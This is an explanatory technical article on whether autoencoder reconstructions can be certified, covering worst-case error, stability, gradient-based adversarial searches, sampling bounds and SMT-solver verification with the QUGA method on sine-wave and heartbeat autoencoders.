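# Can autoencoder reconstructions be certified as reliable?

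## What an autoencoder does and what a guarantee about it can say

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress its input and then rebuild it. The idea goes back to David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams in 1986. *An Introduction to Autoencoders* (Michelucci, 2022) describes the network as an encoder, a decoder and the representation that passes between them. The encoder turns an input x, such as an image or a series of sensor readings, into a list of numbers called the latent code, which is usually much shorter than x. The decoder turns the code into a reconstruction, f(x), of the same size as x. For example, *Quality Guarantees for Autoencoders via Unsupervised Adversarial Attacks* (Böing, Roy and colleagues) describes a small autoencoder, trained on heartbeat recordings, that compresses 35 readings into 5 numbers and expands them back to 35.

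Training needs no labels, because the target for each input is the input itself. Backpropagation adjusts the network's weights step by step to reduce the mean squared error, which is the squared difference between x and f(x) averaged over a training set. Because the code has less room than the input, it loses some detail and keeps mostly the patterns that recur in the training data. The network therefore tends to reconstruct inputs that resemble many training examples with little error, and unusual inputs less accurately.

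Diederik Kingma and Max Welling introduced a variant, the variational autoencoder (VAE), in 2013. Its encoder outputs a probability distribution, often a bell curve for each number in the code, and the code is drawn at random from that distribution, so the same input can produce different reconstructions on two runs. To give a guarantee about a VAE, we must therefore either remove the randomness, for instance by always using the centre of the distribution, or state the guarantee in terms of probabilities. In the definitions below, f is an ordinary autoencoder, which always gives the same reconstruction for the same input.

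### What "reliable" means depends on the use

Someone who uses an autoencoder for compression keeps the code and throws the original away. Reliability then means f(x) is close to x for every input they might want to store.

In denoising, the user feeds in a corrupted signal x and wants to recover the clean signal. An f(x) very close to x would be a failure because it would still contain the noise, so the relevant distance is between f(x) and the clean signal. *Safety and Robustness Verification of Autoencoder-Based Regression Models using the NNV Tool* (2022) treats a case of this kind, in which signals from a device may contain sudden spikes. It checks whether the reconstruction of a faulty signal stays within fixed limits on either side of the uninterrupted one.

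In anomaly detection, an operator trains the autoencoder on normal data and flags an input x as anomalous if its reconstruction error, the distance between x and f(x), is above a threshold. Normal inputs must have low error, which is the compression requirement again, and anomalies must have high error, but the autoencoder reconstructs some anomalies almost perfectly. To rule that out over a set of inputs, a proof has to show that the error stays above the threshold for all of them. Böing (2023), in *Verification of Unsupervised Neural Networks*, cautions that such proofs describe only the autoencoder, not the data. A proof that the error exceeds the threshold throughout a region shows that the detector will flag everything in that region, but not whether real faults ever occur there.

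### Why a low average error settles so little

People usually judge an autoencoder by its mean squared error on a held-out test set. Averaging dilutes rare failures, so if one input in 10,000 has a squared error of 50, it raises the mean by only 0.005. The mean also leaves out the infinitely many inputs outside the test set.

A low average error does not guarantee a low worst-case error. Suppose the data are points on a circle of radius 1 and the code is a single number. The natural code is the angle, which would have to jump from 360 degrees back to 0 where the circle closes. But the networks in question compute continuous functions, which cannot jump, so the encoder has to go back through all the values in between over some short arc. Inputs on that arc are reconstructed at points all around the circle, and one of them lands almost opposite where it started, with an error of nearly 2. If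 the arc is a thousandth of the circumference, the mean squared error is 0.004 or less, but the worst error is still near 2, and a random test set of 1,000 points has about a 37% chance of missing the arc.

A better design does not solve the problem. By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, any continuous function that assigns a number to each point of a circle assigns the same number to some pair of opposite points. The decoder therefore gives both points the same output. Since the points are 2 apart, at least one of them has an error of 1 or more.

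*Autoencoding Dynamics* (Kvalheim and Sontag, 2025) states the general result for data that fill a closed shape (one without an edge, such as a circle or a sphere) when the code has as many dimensions as the shape. No continuous encoder and decoder can reduce the worst error below a fixed floor, but a suitable pair can make the average error arbitrarily small. Testing on more points is not a sure remedy, because the region of bad reconstructions can avoid every point of any finite training set, as Kvalheim and Sontag had already shown in *Why should autoencoders work?* (2023).

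These theorems concern which autoencoders exist, and training may produce one that is better or worse than those constructed in the proofs. Experiments suggest that it can easily produce a worse one. In one experiment from *Topological Obstructions to Autoencoding* (2021), the data form a knotted circle in three dimensions. A code of two numbers would allow perfect reconstruction, but training got stuck at a solution in which the encoded circle crosses itself.

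### Distance, region and worst-case error

A claim about the worst case must specify how error is measured and over which inputs. The two most common distances are L2, the ordinary straight-line distance, and L-infinity, the largest difference in any single coordinate. L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared differences across coordinates. The two distances can rank the same pair of failures in opposite order. If a reconstruction of 30 readings is off by 0.1 everywhere, its L2 error is about 0.55 and its L-infinity error is 0.1. If it is off by 0.5 at one reading and exact elsewhere, both errors are 0.5. The first reconstruction is therefore slightly worse under L2, while the second is five times worse under L-infinity.

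Training normally minimises squared L2 error, whereas proofs often use L-infinity, partly for convenience. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) note in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, a survey of proof methods, that L-infinity leads to linear constraints, which computers handle well.

The set of inputs that a guarantee covers is its region. A common choice is a box around a reference input x*, containing every x whose coordinates all lie within some ε of those of x*. Böing and colleagues define the worst-case error of an autoencoder f over a region A as

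wce(f, A) = sup { dist(x, f(x)) : x in A }.

The supremum, sup, is the smallest number that no error in the region exceeds. Böing and colleagues leave the choice of A to the user, because it depends on what the user knows about the application. They also note that the error need not be bounded over all possible inputs.

If an autoencoder's code is shorter than its input, the argument about the circle carries over to the surface of a box, and some pair of opposite points gets the same code. On a box that reaches ε to each side, those points lie 2ε apart in L-infinity distance, so the worst-case error is at least ε. This minimum doubles when the box doubles in size, and no finite bound holds over the whole input space. A worst-case error is therefore hard to interpret without the size of its region. For example, an error of 0.30 on a box that reaches 0.25 to each side is close to the best that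 any such autoencoder could achieve.

### Stability, and how it relates to reconstruction error

The second property compares reconstructions with each other. An autoencoder is stable at x*, for chosen numbers ε and δ, if

dist(x*, x) < ε implies dist(f(x*), f(x)) < δ.

In other words, inputs close to the reference input have reconstructions close to the reference input's reconstruction. Böing introduced this definition for autoencoders under the name ε-δ robustness and modelled it on the textbook definition of a continuous function. The textbook definition requires a suitable ε for every δ, however small. Here both are fixed numbers, and the user cares about their size.

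Stability alone does not make an autoencoder useful. An autoencoder that returns the same output for every input, such as a flat line for every heartbeat, is stable for every ε and every δ because all its reconstructions coincide, but it is useless for every purpose described above. Böing gives this example as the reason to judge stability together with other measures. Low reconstruction error is not enough either, because a network that copies its input has zero error everywhere but removes no noise.

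A single extra measurement connects the two properties. Let r be the reconstruction error at x* itself, which anyone can compute by running the autoencoder once. To get from x to f(x), go first from x to x*, then from x* to f(x*), then from f(x*) to f(x). By the triangle inequality the direct route is no longer than the detour:

dist(x, f(x)) ≤ dist(x, x*) + dist(x*, f(x*)) + dist(f(x*), f(x)) < ε + r + δ.

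A proof of stability therefore bounds the reconstruction error over the whole neighbourhood of x*. The constant autoencoder's δ can be arbitrarily small, but its bound is still large when x* is far from the fixed output, because r is large there.

Böing reports that an autoencoder trained to denoise sine curves of 30 time steps is provably stable at the clean curve with ε = 0.288 and δ = 0.1, in L-infinity distance. If, for illustration, it reconstructs the clean curve with an error r of 0.05, then no input in the box has a reconstruction error above 0.288 + 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.438. If the code has fewer than 30 numbers, the lower bound from the previous section also applies, and the worst-case error lies between 0.288 and 0.438.

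For a denoiser, however, the more useful bound uses only the last two legs of the detour, which show that f(x) is always within r + δ of the clean curve. With the same illustrative r, this guarantees that the autoencoder reduces noise of up to 0.288 at every time step to at most 0.15. Böing describes the result as a band of 0.1 around the sine curve itself. But the definition measures from f(x*), so the band is that narrow only if the autoencoder rebuilds the clean curve exactly. Otherwise, r must be added to the 0.1.

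A bound on the error also implies a bound on stability, but a loose one. If W is the worst-case error over the box, then f(x) is within W of x, x is within ε of x*, and x* is within W of f(x*), so f(x) is within 2W + ε of f(x*). With W = 0.3 and ε = 0.288, that bound is 0.888, nearly nine times the δ that Böing proved directly, so it is better to prove stability itself than to derive it from an error bound.

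All these figures hold for one box and one distance, both chosen by a person, and that choice may not capture what the user cares about. For example, if a sine wave of height 1 that completes one cycle in 30 steps is delayed by two steps, an engineer would see the same signal arriving slightly late. But its L-infinity distance from the original is about 0.42, so it lies outside a box of 0.288 around the original, and a proof for that box doesn't cover it. The box also contains countless jagged curves that no sensor would produce, and the proof has to cover all of them. A wider box would include the delayed wave, but it would also include far more jagged curves, which would raise the worst-case error.

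### What a found input settles and what a proof settles

Suppose someone searches a region and finds an input with a reconstruction error of 0.2. The worst-case error in that region is then at least 0.2, a lower bound that anyone can check by running the autoencoder on that input. If the user required errors below 0.1, the autoencoder fails the requirement, and the input that shows this is an adversarial input. A search that finds no large errors does not prove that there are none, because it may have missed the inputs that produce them, like those on the short arc of the circle.

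An upper bound is a value that the error does not exceed for any input in the region, and establishing one requires a proof. If a search has found an error of 0.2 and a proof gives an upper bound of 0.5, the worst-case error lies between those values. This is a guarantee for a user who can tolerate errors of 0.6, but it leaves the question open for one who can tolerate only 0.3. The gap does not show whether the search was too weak or the proof too loose. Better searches raise the lower bound, and sharper proofs reduce the upper bound. For small networks, a logic solver can nearly close the gap.

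When a detector must give anomalies a high score, the guarantee is instead about the smallest reconstruction error in the region. One anomaly that the autoencoder reconstructs well shows that the smallest error is no higher than the error on that anomaly. A proof has to establish a value that the error never drops below.

A program that attempts such proofs is called a verifier. In the standard form given by Liu and colleagues, it checks whether the output lies in a set Y whenever the input lies in a set X. For stability, X is a neighbourhood of x* and Y is a neighbourhood of f(x*). Reconstruction error is harder to fit into this form because it compares the output with the input, which varies across X. Adding a final layer that subtracts x from f(x) solves this, since the verifier can then check whether the difference stays within the tolerated size.

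The verifier may report that the property holds, that it fails, or that the result is unknown. It is sound if it never declares a false property true, and complete if, given enough time, it always settles whether the property holds. Many fast verifiers are sound but incomplete because they replace the exact set of possible outputs with a larger set that is easier to compute. If the larger set stays inside Y, the property holds. If it extends beyond Y, the part outside may contain no real outputs, so the verifier should return "unknown". *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) also requires a sound verifier to report only genuine counterexamples.

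Soundness and completeness can each be trivial to achieve without the other. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound because it never declares a false property true. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) counts a verifier as complete if it confirms every true property. By that definition, the paper notes, an ordinary search for adversarial inputs is complete if it answers "true" whenever it finds none, even though it also approves every false property whose counterexamples it misses. The paper's main concern is a limit on soundness. Verifiers analyze a network that computes with exact numbers, but the deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic, in which the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. That order can change with the hardware and software, or even from one run to the next, so a proof about the exact network may not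 hold for the deployed one.

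## Searching for bad reconstructions with gradients and samples

Anyone with a copy of an autoencoder can search for inputs that it reconstructs badly. Using the gradient of the error with respect to the input is faster than trying random inputs, because the gradient shows how to change each pixel or reading to raise the error fastest. Backpropagation computes this gradient much as it does in training, except that the weights stay fixed and the input changes.

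The standard search of this kind is projected gradient descent (PGD). Suppose the region is a box that reaches ε to each side of an image x, and φ(d) is the quantity to maximise at the perturbed image x + d. PGD starts from a random d in the box and repeats the update

d ← clip(d + α · sign(∇φ(d))).

Here α is the step size, sign keeps only the direction of change for each pixel, and clip moves any coordinate that has left the box back to its edge. If φ is the reconstruction error, the largest value found during the search is a lower bound on the worst-case error. Attacks on autoencoders differ mainly in their choice of φ.

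### Matching the code of another image

Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016), in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, wanted to alter an image slightly and have the autoencoder output a completely different one, the target. They first minimised the distance between the output and the target, but this only blurred the reconstruction. They then attacked the latent code instead:

minimise Δ(z_a, z_t) + C‖d‖ over d, with every pixel of x + d within the valid range.

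Here z_a is the code of x + d, z_t is the code of the target, and C sets how heavily the search penalises changes to the image. For an ordinary autoencoder, Δ is the L2 distance. A VAE's codes are probability distributions, so Δ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another. If the encoder outputs a bell curve for each number in the code, with centre μ and standard deviation σ, that number contributes

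½ [ (σ_a² + (μ_a − μ_t)²) / σ_t² − 1 − ln(σ_a² / σ_t²) ].

This is zero only when the two curves coincide. If the whole sum is zero, the decoder receives the same codes as it would for the target, so it reconstructs the target. The error at x + d is then at least the distance from x + d to the target, minus the target's reconstruction error. In *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders*, Barrett, Camuto and colleagues (2022) replace the penalty with a fixed budget, ‖d‖ ≤ c, which makes models easier to compare.

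Tabacof and colleagues ran the attack on small networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and photographs of house numbers (SVHN), with codes of 20 and 100 numbers. They picked 25 random pairs of original and target images and tried 100 values of C for each pair, from 2⁻²⁰ to 2²⁰. For each value, they measured how far the input had moved and how far the reconstruction still was from the target.

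Tabacof and colleagues found that perturbations of the size that fools image classifiers left the reconstructions essentially unchanged. Making a reconstruction more similar to the target required a roughly proportional increase in distortion, until the code matched the target's. VAEs were slightly more resistant than ordinary autoencoders, and the digit models were much more resistant than the house-number models. With a hand-tuned C, some altered images still resembled the original while their reconstructions approached the target. Tabacof and colleagues conclude that autoencoders are much more robust than classifiers, but they tested only small networks and one kind of attack.

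### Pushing the reconstruction as far as possible

The maximum-damage attack has no target. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*, introduced it for VAEs. With a budget c, it is

maximise ‖g(μ(x + d) + η·σ(x + d)) − g(μ(x))‖ over all d with ‖d‖ ≤ c,

where g is the decoder, μ and σ are the encoder's outputs, and η is the random noise used to draw a code. The paper describes this in words as the distance to the original image, but the formula measures the distance to that image's reconstruction. The attack therefore tests stability. It still implies something about reconstruction error. For an autoencoder without randomness, if a perturbation of size c moves the reconstruction by D, and r is the error at x, then the triangle inequality gives an error of at least D − c − r at the perturbed input.

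Because a VAE's output is random, Camuto and colleagues count the VAE as robust to a perturbation if the new reconstruction is more likely than not to be within a chosen distance δ of g(μ(x)). The margin at x is the largest radius within which this holds for every perturbation. To estimate the margin, they start with a radius of 10, run the maximum-damage attack with five restarts, and count how often the reconstruction is within δ of g(μ(x)). If this happens less than half the time, they shrink the radius and try again.

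The procedure stops at a radius where the attack fails. The attack succeeded at the previous, slightly larger radius, so the true margin cannot be much larger than the estimate, apart from sampling error. But it could be far smaller if a stronger attack would succeed closer to x. The estimate is therefore an upper bound on the margin, whereas a guarantee needs a lower bound.

Camuto and colleagues also derive a lower bound:

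margin ≥ σ_min · Φ⁻¹(p) / ‖J‖ + higher-order terms.

Here σ_min is the smallest standard deviation in the code, and p is the probability that the reconstruction lands within δ for an unperturbed input. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. J is the matrix of derivatives of μ with respect to the input, and ‖J‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The worst case is a flat boundary between good and bad codes, perpendicular to the direction in which the code varies least. The centre of the code must then move by σ_min · Φ⁻¹(p) before half the draws fall on the bad side, and ‖J‖ limits how far it moves per unit of perturbation. If σ_min is 0.1, p is 0.9 and ‖J‖ is 0.5, the bound is 0.1 × 1.28 / 0.5, or about 0.26.

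This is a certificate only if the perturbation leaves σ unchanged and μ is close enough to linear for the higher-order terms to be ignored. Evaluating the formula does not check either condition. The higher-order terms are exactly zero if the encoder uses the ReLU activation, max(0, x), and the ball of that radius lies within a single affine piece, a part of input space on which the network is one linear map plus a constant. In tests with five trained networks and 25 inputs, the attack-based estimates rose almost linearly with the formula's values. The formula is therefore useful for comparing VAEs, even where it does not certify a particular one.

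### Stronger attacks in 2025 and 2026

Recent work shows how much the measured robustness of an autoencoder can depend on the search. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration*, trace some failed attacks to layers that almost flatten certain directions. The gradient passes back through the same layers and shrinks towards zero, so the search stalls even though damaging inputs exist. Their remedy is to maximise a product,

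D_out · (D_1 + D_2 + … + D_(n−1)),

where D_out is the change in the output and the other terms are the changes after each intermediate layer. By the product rule, the gradient includes D_out times the gradients of the intermediate changes, so the search can continue when the gradient of D_out itself has almost vanished.

Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues used a new attack to search for single perturbations that damage many images at once. On DiffAE, an autoencoder with one severely flattening layer, it changed the output 14 to 16% more than the strongest earlier attack. On two models without such layers, it did about as well as the earlier attacks. It gained the most on NVAE, a deep VAE, when a defence adjusted the latent codes before decoding. It did up to twice as much damage there, so a tester with only the older attack could have missed up to half the damage the new one found.

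The step size can matter just as much. In *Control Your View*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) attack learned image codecs. These are autoencoders that also round the code so that it takes few bits to store. Like Tabacof and colleagues, they want the output to show a chosen target. A codec reproduces most images almost exactly, so at first the gradient points from the original image towards the target. PGD moves the pixels in that direction until they reach the edge of the box, which leaves only a faint overlay of the target. To get closer to the target, the search must find narrow zones where the codec amplifies small changes.

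On one codec, fixed step sizes of 0.001 and 0.005 never improved on the overlay in 500 steps with an ε of 0.08 (pixel values range from 0 to 1). A step size of 0.01 did, but it was too large to converge on a good solution. Liang and colleagues solved this by starting with large steps and halving the step size after each fifth of the run. On four codecs, with ε raised to 0.10, the outputs typically differed from the target by 0.07 to 0.12 per pixel, which was close enough to show the target's content. Two of the codecs needed 40,000 steps per image.

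So small changes could turn one image into another after all. The networks, the size of the changes and the length of the search all differ from 2016, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference in results comes from the better search. The overlay suggests one reason why attacking the output directly may have failed in 2016.

In *Bitstream Collisions in Neural Image Compression via Adversarial Perturbations*, Madden, Dorje and Li (2025) extend the latent attack until two different images compress to identical files. As with the opposite points on the circle, at least one of the images then has an error of at least half the distance between them. Ordinary PGD mostly failed here too, because either the codes did not get close enough or the altered image turned into the target. The attack worked once Madden and colleagues set most of the gradient to zero, so that only every third row of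 pixels could change.

An attack that only has to increase the error can be much simpler. In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) use 20 steps of PGD to maximise the distance between x + d and its reconstruction. They attack the autoencoders in image generators such as Stable Diffusion and Flux. Some detectors classify an image as AI-generated if such an autoencoder reconstructs it well, so a higher error helps a fake pass as real. Changing each pixel by 3 or 4 brightness levels out of 255 was generally enough to make three detectors no better than chance. These detectors measure error with LPIPS, a distance designed to match human perception, and the attack was considerably weaker when it maximised mean squared error instead.

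### What a failed search shows

A gradient search may fail because the region contains no bad input, or because the search stopped at a local maximum, where every small step lowers φ although higher values exist elsewhere. The search may also have had no gradient to follow. For example, if the circle autoencoder described earlier is exact outside its short arc of bad reconstructions, the error and its gradient are both zero on the rest of the circle, so a search that starts there never moves. Only a proved upper bound, like those researchers have computed for some image decoders, can show how close PGD came to the worst case.

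Defences make the problem worse because they can stop the search from finding bad inputs without removing those inputs. Barrett and colleagues point out that, for other kinds of model, stronger attacks have repeatedly broken defences that had looked good in tests, and they expect the same for VAEs. Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues (2026) report a clear case in *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers*. A tokenizer is an autoencoder whose code is a sequence of entries from a fixed list. In their tests, a classifier diagnoses disease from the reconstructed image, and they score it by AUC, which is 1 for a perfect ranking of sick and healthy cases, 0.5 for chance and 0 for a completely reversed ranking.

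Three defences based on extra training of the encoder, the decoder or both had AUCs between 0.858 and 0.996 against attacks that did not take the defence into account. Loughzali and colleagues then attacked the defended systems directly. Because rounding to the nearest entry has zero gradient almost everywhere, they computed the gradient as if rounding left its input unchanged. The AUC fell to about 0 on three of the four tokenizers. On the fourth, it was between 0.014 and 0.781 on two of the three datasets.

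A search can also fail because it uses the wrong φ. On the undefended tokenizers, an attack that pushed the codes as far as possible left the AUC for reconstructed images between 0.85 and 0.92. An attack with the same budget that targeted the diagnosis reduced the AUC to 0.013 or less. The survey *End-to-End Learned Image Coding* (2026) reasonably recommends attacks as stress tests for codecs.

### What random samples show

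Random sampling finds fewer failures than a good gradient search, but a run without failures supports a precise statistical claim. Let p be the share of bad inputs under the distribution from which the tester draws. The probability that n independent samples all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 0.05 when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

If n random samples include no bad inputs, the tester can be 95% confident that the share of bad inputs is below about 3/n, because a larger share would produce this result less than 5% of the time.

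For n = 10,000, the limit is 0.0003. If a monitor passes all of a patient's heartbeats through an autoencoder, about 100,000 a day, then 10,000 clean samples are compatible with up to 30 bad reconstructions a day. Lowering that limit to one a day would require 300,000 clean samples.

The limit applies to how common failures are, not how severe they are. On the circle, 1,000 clean samples put the share of bad points below 0.3%. The bad arc fits within that limit because it makes up only 0.1% of the circle, yet the error on it reaches nearly 2. For small networks, a logic solver can search for such an input systematically.

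The limit also holds only for the distribution sampled. Tests on healthy hearts do not bound the failure rate on diseased ones. Uniform samples from a box bound the share of its volume that is bad, but in many dimensions a wide region can have a tiny volume. In 35 dimensions, a region half as wide as the box along every axis fills about 3 parts in 100 billion of its volume. If every input in that region were bad, 10,000 uniform samples from the box would have about a 3 in 10 million chance of including one.

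The rule applies to independent random starting points for PGD, but not to its successive steps, which are not independent samples. If PGD fails from all n starting points, the share of all starting points from which it would succeed is probably below 3/n. Small n requires the exact formula, which gives an upper bound of 45% for the five restarts that Camuto and colleagues used, so PGD could fail all five times even if it would succeed from almost half of all starting points.

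### How a search becomes a proof

Testing finitely many points can prove something about all the points in between if the error cannot change too quickly from one to the next. The Lipschitz constant L of an autoencoder f is the smallest number for which

dist(f(x), f(y)) ≤ L · dist(x, y)

for all inputs x and y. If the input moves by some distance, the reconstruction moves by at most L times that distance. The gap between the two can therefore change by at most 1 + L times the distance, so the reconstruction error has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 + L.

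Now place a grid in the region so that every input is within a distance h of some grid point. If E is the largest error on the grid, then

E ≤ worst-case error ≤ E + (1 + L) · h.

The upper bound is a proof, and a finer grid brings it as close to E as the user likes.

This is practical on the circle. The bad autoencoder's output has to travel back around almost the whole circle while the input crosses a thousandth of it, so L is about 1,000. With h = 0.0001, measured along the circle, the gap between the bounds is about 0.1, and roughly 31,000 evenly spaced points are enough, even if none of them lands on the worst input.

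The number of grid points grows exponentially with the dimension. The heartbeat autoencoder has 35 readings, and its box reaches 0.25 to each side. With L-infinity distance, dividing each axis into ten equal parts and putting a grid point at the centre of each small box makes h equal to 0.025. If L were 2, the upper bound would exceed E by only 0.075. But this grid requires 10³⁵ evaluations, which would take about 3 × 10¹⁸ years at a billion per second.

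The user also needs a value for L that is certain not to be too low. Comparing pairs of sampled inputs gives only a lower bound on L. For a ReLU network, multiplying the largest stretch of each layer gives a valid upper bound, but often a very loose one, because consecutive layers may stretch different directions most. If the product were 100 when the true L was 2, the same precision would require 337 points per axis and about 10⁸⁸ evaluations. Barrett and colleagues limit L during training, but a smaller L does not remove the exponent of 35.

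A grid over the 5 numbers of the latent code would need only 100,000 points and could bound the decoder's output, but the reconstruction error also depends on the original 35 readings. To bound the error over the whole box, a proof has to cover infinitely many inputs at a time. This is possible because a ReLU network is made of affine pieces. On each piece, the error in every coordinate is a linear function of the input plus a constant, so a solver can find its extremes without testing points one by one.

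## Computing the worst reconstruction error with a logic solver

The heartbeat autoencoder has too many inputs for a grid, but only five ReLU neurons. Each neuron outputs either its weighted sum or zero, which gives at most 2⁵ = 32 combinations, so the network has at most 32 affine pieces. On each piece, the largest error at a given reading is the larger of two maxima, that of the difference between input and output and that of its negative. With 35 readings, the worst-case error over a box is therefore the largest of at most 35 × 2 × 32 = 2,240 maxima. Linear programming, the standard method for optimising a linear function under linear constraints, can compute each one exactly.

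QUGA, a method by Böing and colleagues (2020), encodes the condition that some input in a region has a reconstruction error above ε as a logical formula. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver then either finds such an input or proves that none exists. Repeating this with different values of ε narrows the range in which the worst-case error can lie.

### What the method can handle

The formula must use only linear arithmetic, which allows adding variables and multiplying them by constants, but not multiplying two variables together. The network may therefore contain only linear and ReLU neurons. Böing notes that convolutional and pooling layers can also be expressed in linear arithmetic, but smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid cannot.

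The distance has to be L-infinity or L1, which is the sum of the absolute differences across coordinates. L2 involves squares, and Böing and colleagues consider non-linear formulas too computationally demanding to solve. The method therefore cannot directly certify the squared L2 error that training minimises. An L-infinity bound implies only a loose L2 bound. With 35 readings, the L2 error is at most √35, or about 5.9, times the largest error at any single reading.

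The region must be a polytope, which is a bounded shape with flat faces, or a union of finitely many polytopes. A box around 35 readings is a simple polytope with 70 faces. A box around a sine wave contains jagged curves that no sensor would produce, and it leaves out a slightly delayed copy of the wave. More elaborate polytopes could fix both faults. To exclude the jagged curves, a user could require neighbouring readings to differ by at most, say, 0.3, which adds two inequalities per pair. This limit still allows a wave of height 1 with 35 steps per cycle, whose steepest step is about 0.18. A union of 35 such polytopes, one for each possible delay, would cover the delayed copies. Böing and colleagues used only boxes in their experiments.

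### From the network to a formula

The formula joins three parts with "and". The network part has a variable for every neuron and a constraint that ties each variable to the layer before. For a ReLU neuron with output v and weighted sum s (including the constant that the neuron adds), the constraint is

(s < 0 and v = 0) or (s ≥ 0 and v = s).

A linear neuron needs only v = s. The region part lists the inequalities that define the polytope. If there are several polytopes, it joins their lists with "or". For L-infinity distance, the error part requires that at least one coordinate i satisfies

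x_i − f_i(x) > ε or f_i(x) − x_i > ε.

For L1, it instead requires the sum of the absolute differences to exceed ε, with an if-then-else condition for each absolute value.

Böing and colleagues prove that this formula has a solution exactly when the region contains an input with an error above ε. In one half of the proof, they take such an input and set each variable to the value its neuron has when the autoencoder runs on that input, which satisfies all three parts of the formula. So if the solver proves that the formula has no solution, ε is an upper bound on the worst-case error in the region.

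The other half shows that every solution contains a genuine adversarial input. If the variables of one layer match the neurons' actual values, the constraints force the variables of the next layer to match too, so the output variables equal the autoencoder's actual output for that input. This rules out false alarms. Unlike a verifier that works with an enlarged set of outputs, the method therefore never has to return "unknown", although it may take a very long time to finish.

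The first half of the theorem, as Böing and colleagues originally published it, omits the region. This omission makes the statement false, because a bad input outside the region does not give the formula a solution. Böing, Roy and colleagues (2021) state the theorem correctly in *Introducing Quality Guarantees for Autoencoders*.

The solver, Microsoft's Z3, calculates with exact fractions, so rounding errors cannot invalidate its proofs. However, the proof describes a network that does not round, unlike the deployed one.

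### An example with two inputs

Böing and colleagues illustrate the formula with an autoencoder that has two inputs and one hidden neuron:

h = max(0, x₁ − x₂), f(x) = (2h, −2h).

The region is the box in which both inputs lie between −1 and 1. (The paper misprints the constraint for the second output, setting it equal to −2 times itself, which would force it to be 0, and Böing's thesis repeats the misprint. The weights in the accompanying diagram of the network give −2h.)

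This network is small enough that we can find the worst-case error by hand. The line x₁ = x₂ divides the box into two triangles, one for each affine piece. On each triangle, the error in either coordinate is the absolute value of a linear function, so it is largest at a corner. The corners (−1, −1), (1, 1) and (−1, 1) all give h = 0 and an error of 1. At (1, −1), h is 2 and the output is (4, −4), so both coordinates are off by 3, which is the worst-case error.

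Suppose the solver must use logic to find an error above 3.0625. Bjørner and Nachmanson explain in *Navigating the Universe of Z3 Theory Solvers* that Z3 combines two programs. One treats each inequality as just a true-or-false statement and looks for a combination of these values that satisfies the formula's logical structure. The other checks whether the chosen inequalities can all hold at once.

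Suppose the first program chooses "the neuron is active" and "the first output exceeds x₁ by more than 3.0625". When the neuron is active, the first output exceeds x₁ by 2(x₁ − x₂) − x₁ = x₁ − 2x₂, which is at most 3 because x₁ is at most 1 and x₂ is at least −1. The arithmetic program therefore reports a conflict and identifies the inequalities that cause it, and Z3 adds a rule that forbids choosing them together again. The neuron has two states and the error part offers four alternatives (two coordinates and two signs), so after at most eight such conflicts no combination is left. This proves that no error exceeds 3.0625.

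In larger networks, the added rules can greatly reduce computation. Böing writes that a general-purpose solver must explore every combination of active and inactive neurons before it can rule out a solution. That is the worst case, because a conflict involving the states of only two neurons eliminates a quarter of all combinations at once.

### Closing in on the worst-case error

Each query determines whether any reconstruction error exceeds one value of ε. To find the worst-case error, Böing and colleagues choose a starting value and an accuracy δ. If some error exceeds the starting value, they double ε until none does. If no error exceeds it, they halve ε until one does, or stop once ε falls below δ. The worst-case error then lies between a lower bound that some error exceeds and an upper bound that none does. They test the midpoint of this interval, move one bound there, and repeat until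 the interval is narrower than 2δ, then take its midpoint as the result.

The doubling always ends because the error is continuous and the region is bounded and includes its edges, so the error has a maximum there. The halving takes few queries, since ten times the accuracy requires only three or four more.

In the two-input example, let the starting value be 1 and δ be 0.1. There are errors above 1 and above 2 but none above 4. The published procedure leaves the lower end at 1 during the doubling, so the first bracket runs from 1 to 4. The next queries are

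- 2.5, which some input exceeds
- 3.25, which none does
- 2.875, which some input exceeds
- 3.0625, which none does.

The bracket from 2.875 to 3.0625 is 0.1875 wide, less than 2δ, so the search stops after seven queries and returns 2.96875. A second theorem guarantees that this value is within δ of the true worst-case error. However, it is not an upper bound, because the true error is 3. A user who needs a certificate should quote the upper end of the bracket, 3.0625.

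The search could also use the input that the solver returns with each "yes". The autoencoder's error on that input may be far above the ε in the query, in which case the lower end could move up to that error. For example, if the first query returned the point (1, −1), the lower end could move straight from 1 to 3.

Random sampling does poorly even on this small box. Only points close to the corner (1, −1) have errors above 2.875, and they make up about 0.13% of the area, so a sample of 1,000 points has a 27% chance of missing them all.

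PGD does much better. From any starting point with x₁ > x₂, the gradient leads to the corner (1, −1), where the search finds the error of 3 exactly. From a starting point with x₁ < x₂, it leads to an edge of the box and gets stuck at an error of 1. Half of all starting points therefore fail, but ten random ones would all fail only about once in 1,000 attempts. For this network, the solver's advantage over PGD is that it proves no larger error exists.

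### Sine waves and heartbeats

Böing and colleagues tested QUGA on autoencoders with 35 inputs, 5 hidden ReLU neurons and 35 linear outputs. They cut noisy sine waves with 35 or 105 time steps per cycle into windows of 35 steps, so each window shows either a full cycle of the shorter wave or a third of a cycle of the longer one. They also used ECG5000, a collection of heartbeat recordings, and cut each heartbeat of 140 readings into four windows.

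The regions were boxes of width 0.2 around the sine curves and boxes with a margin of 0.25 around the mean heartbeat of each of two classes. Böing and colleagues set δ to 0.025 and compared the solver's result with the largest L-infinity error among random samples from the same box. The code and proofs are in KDD-OpenSource's *QUGA* repository.

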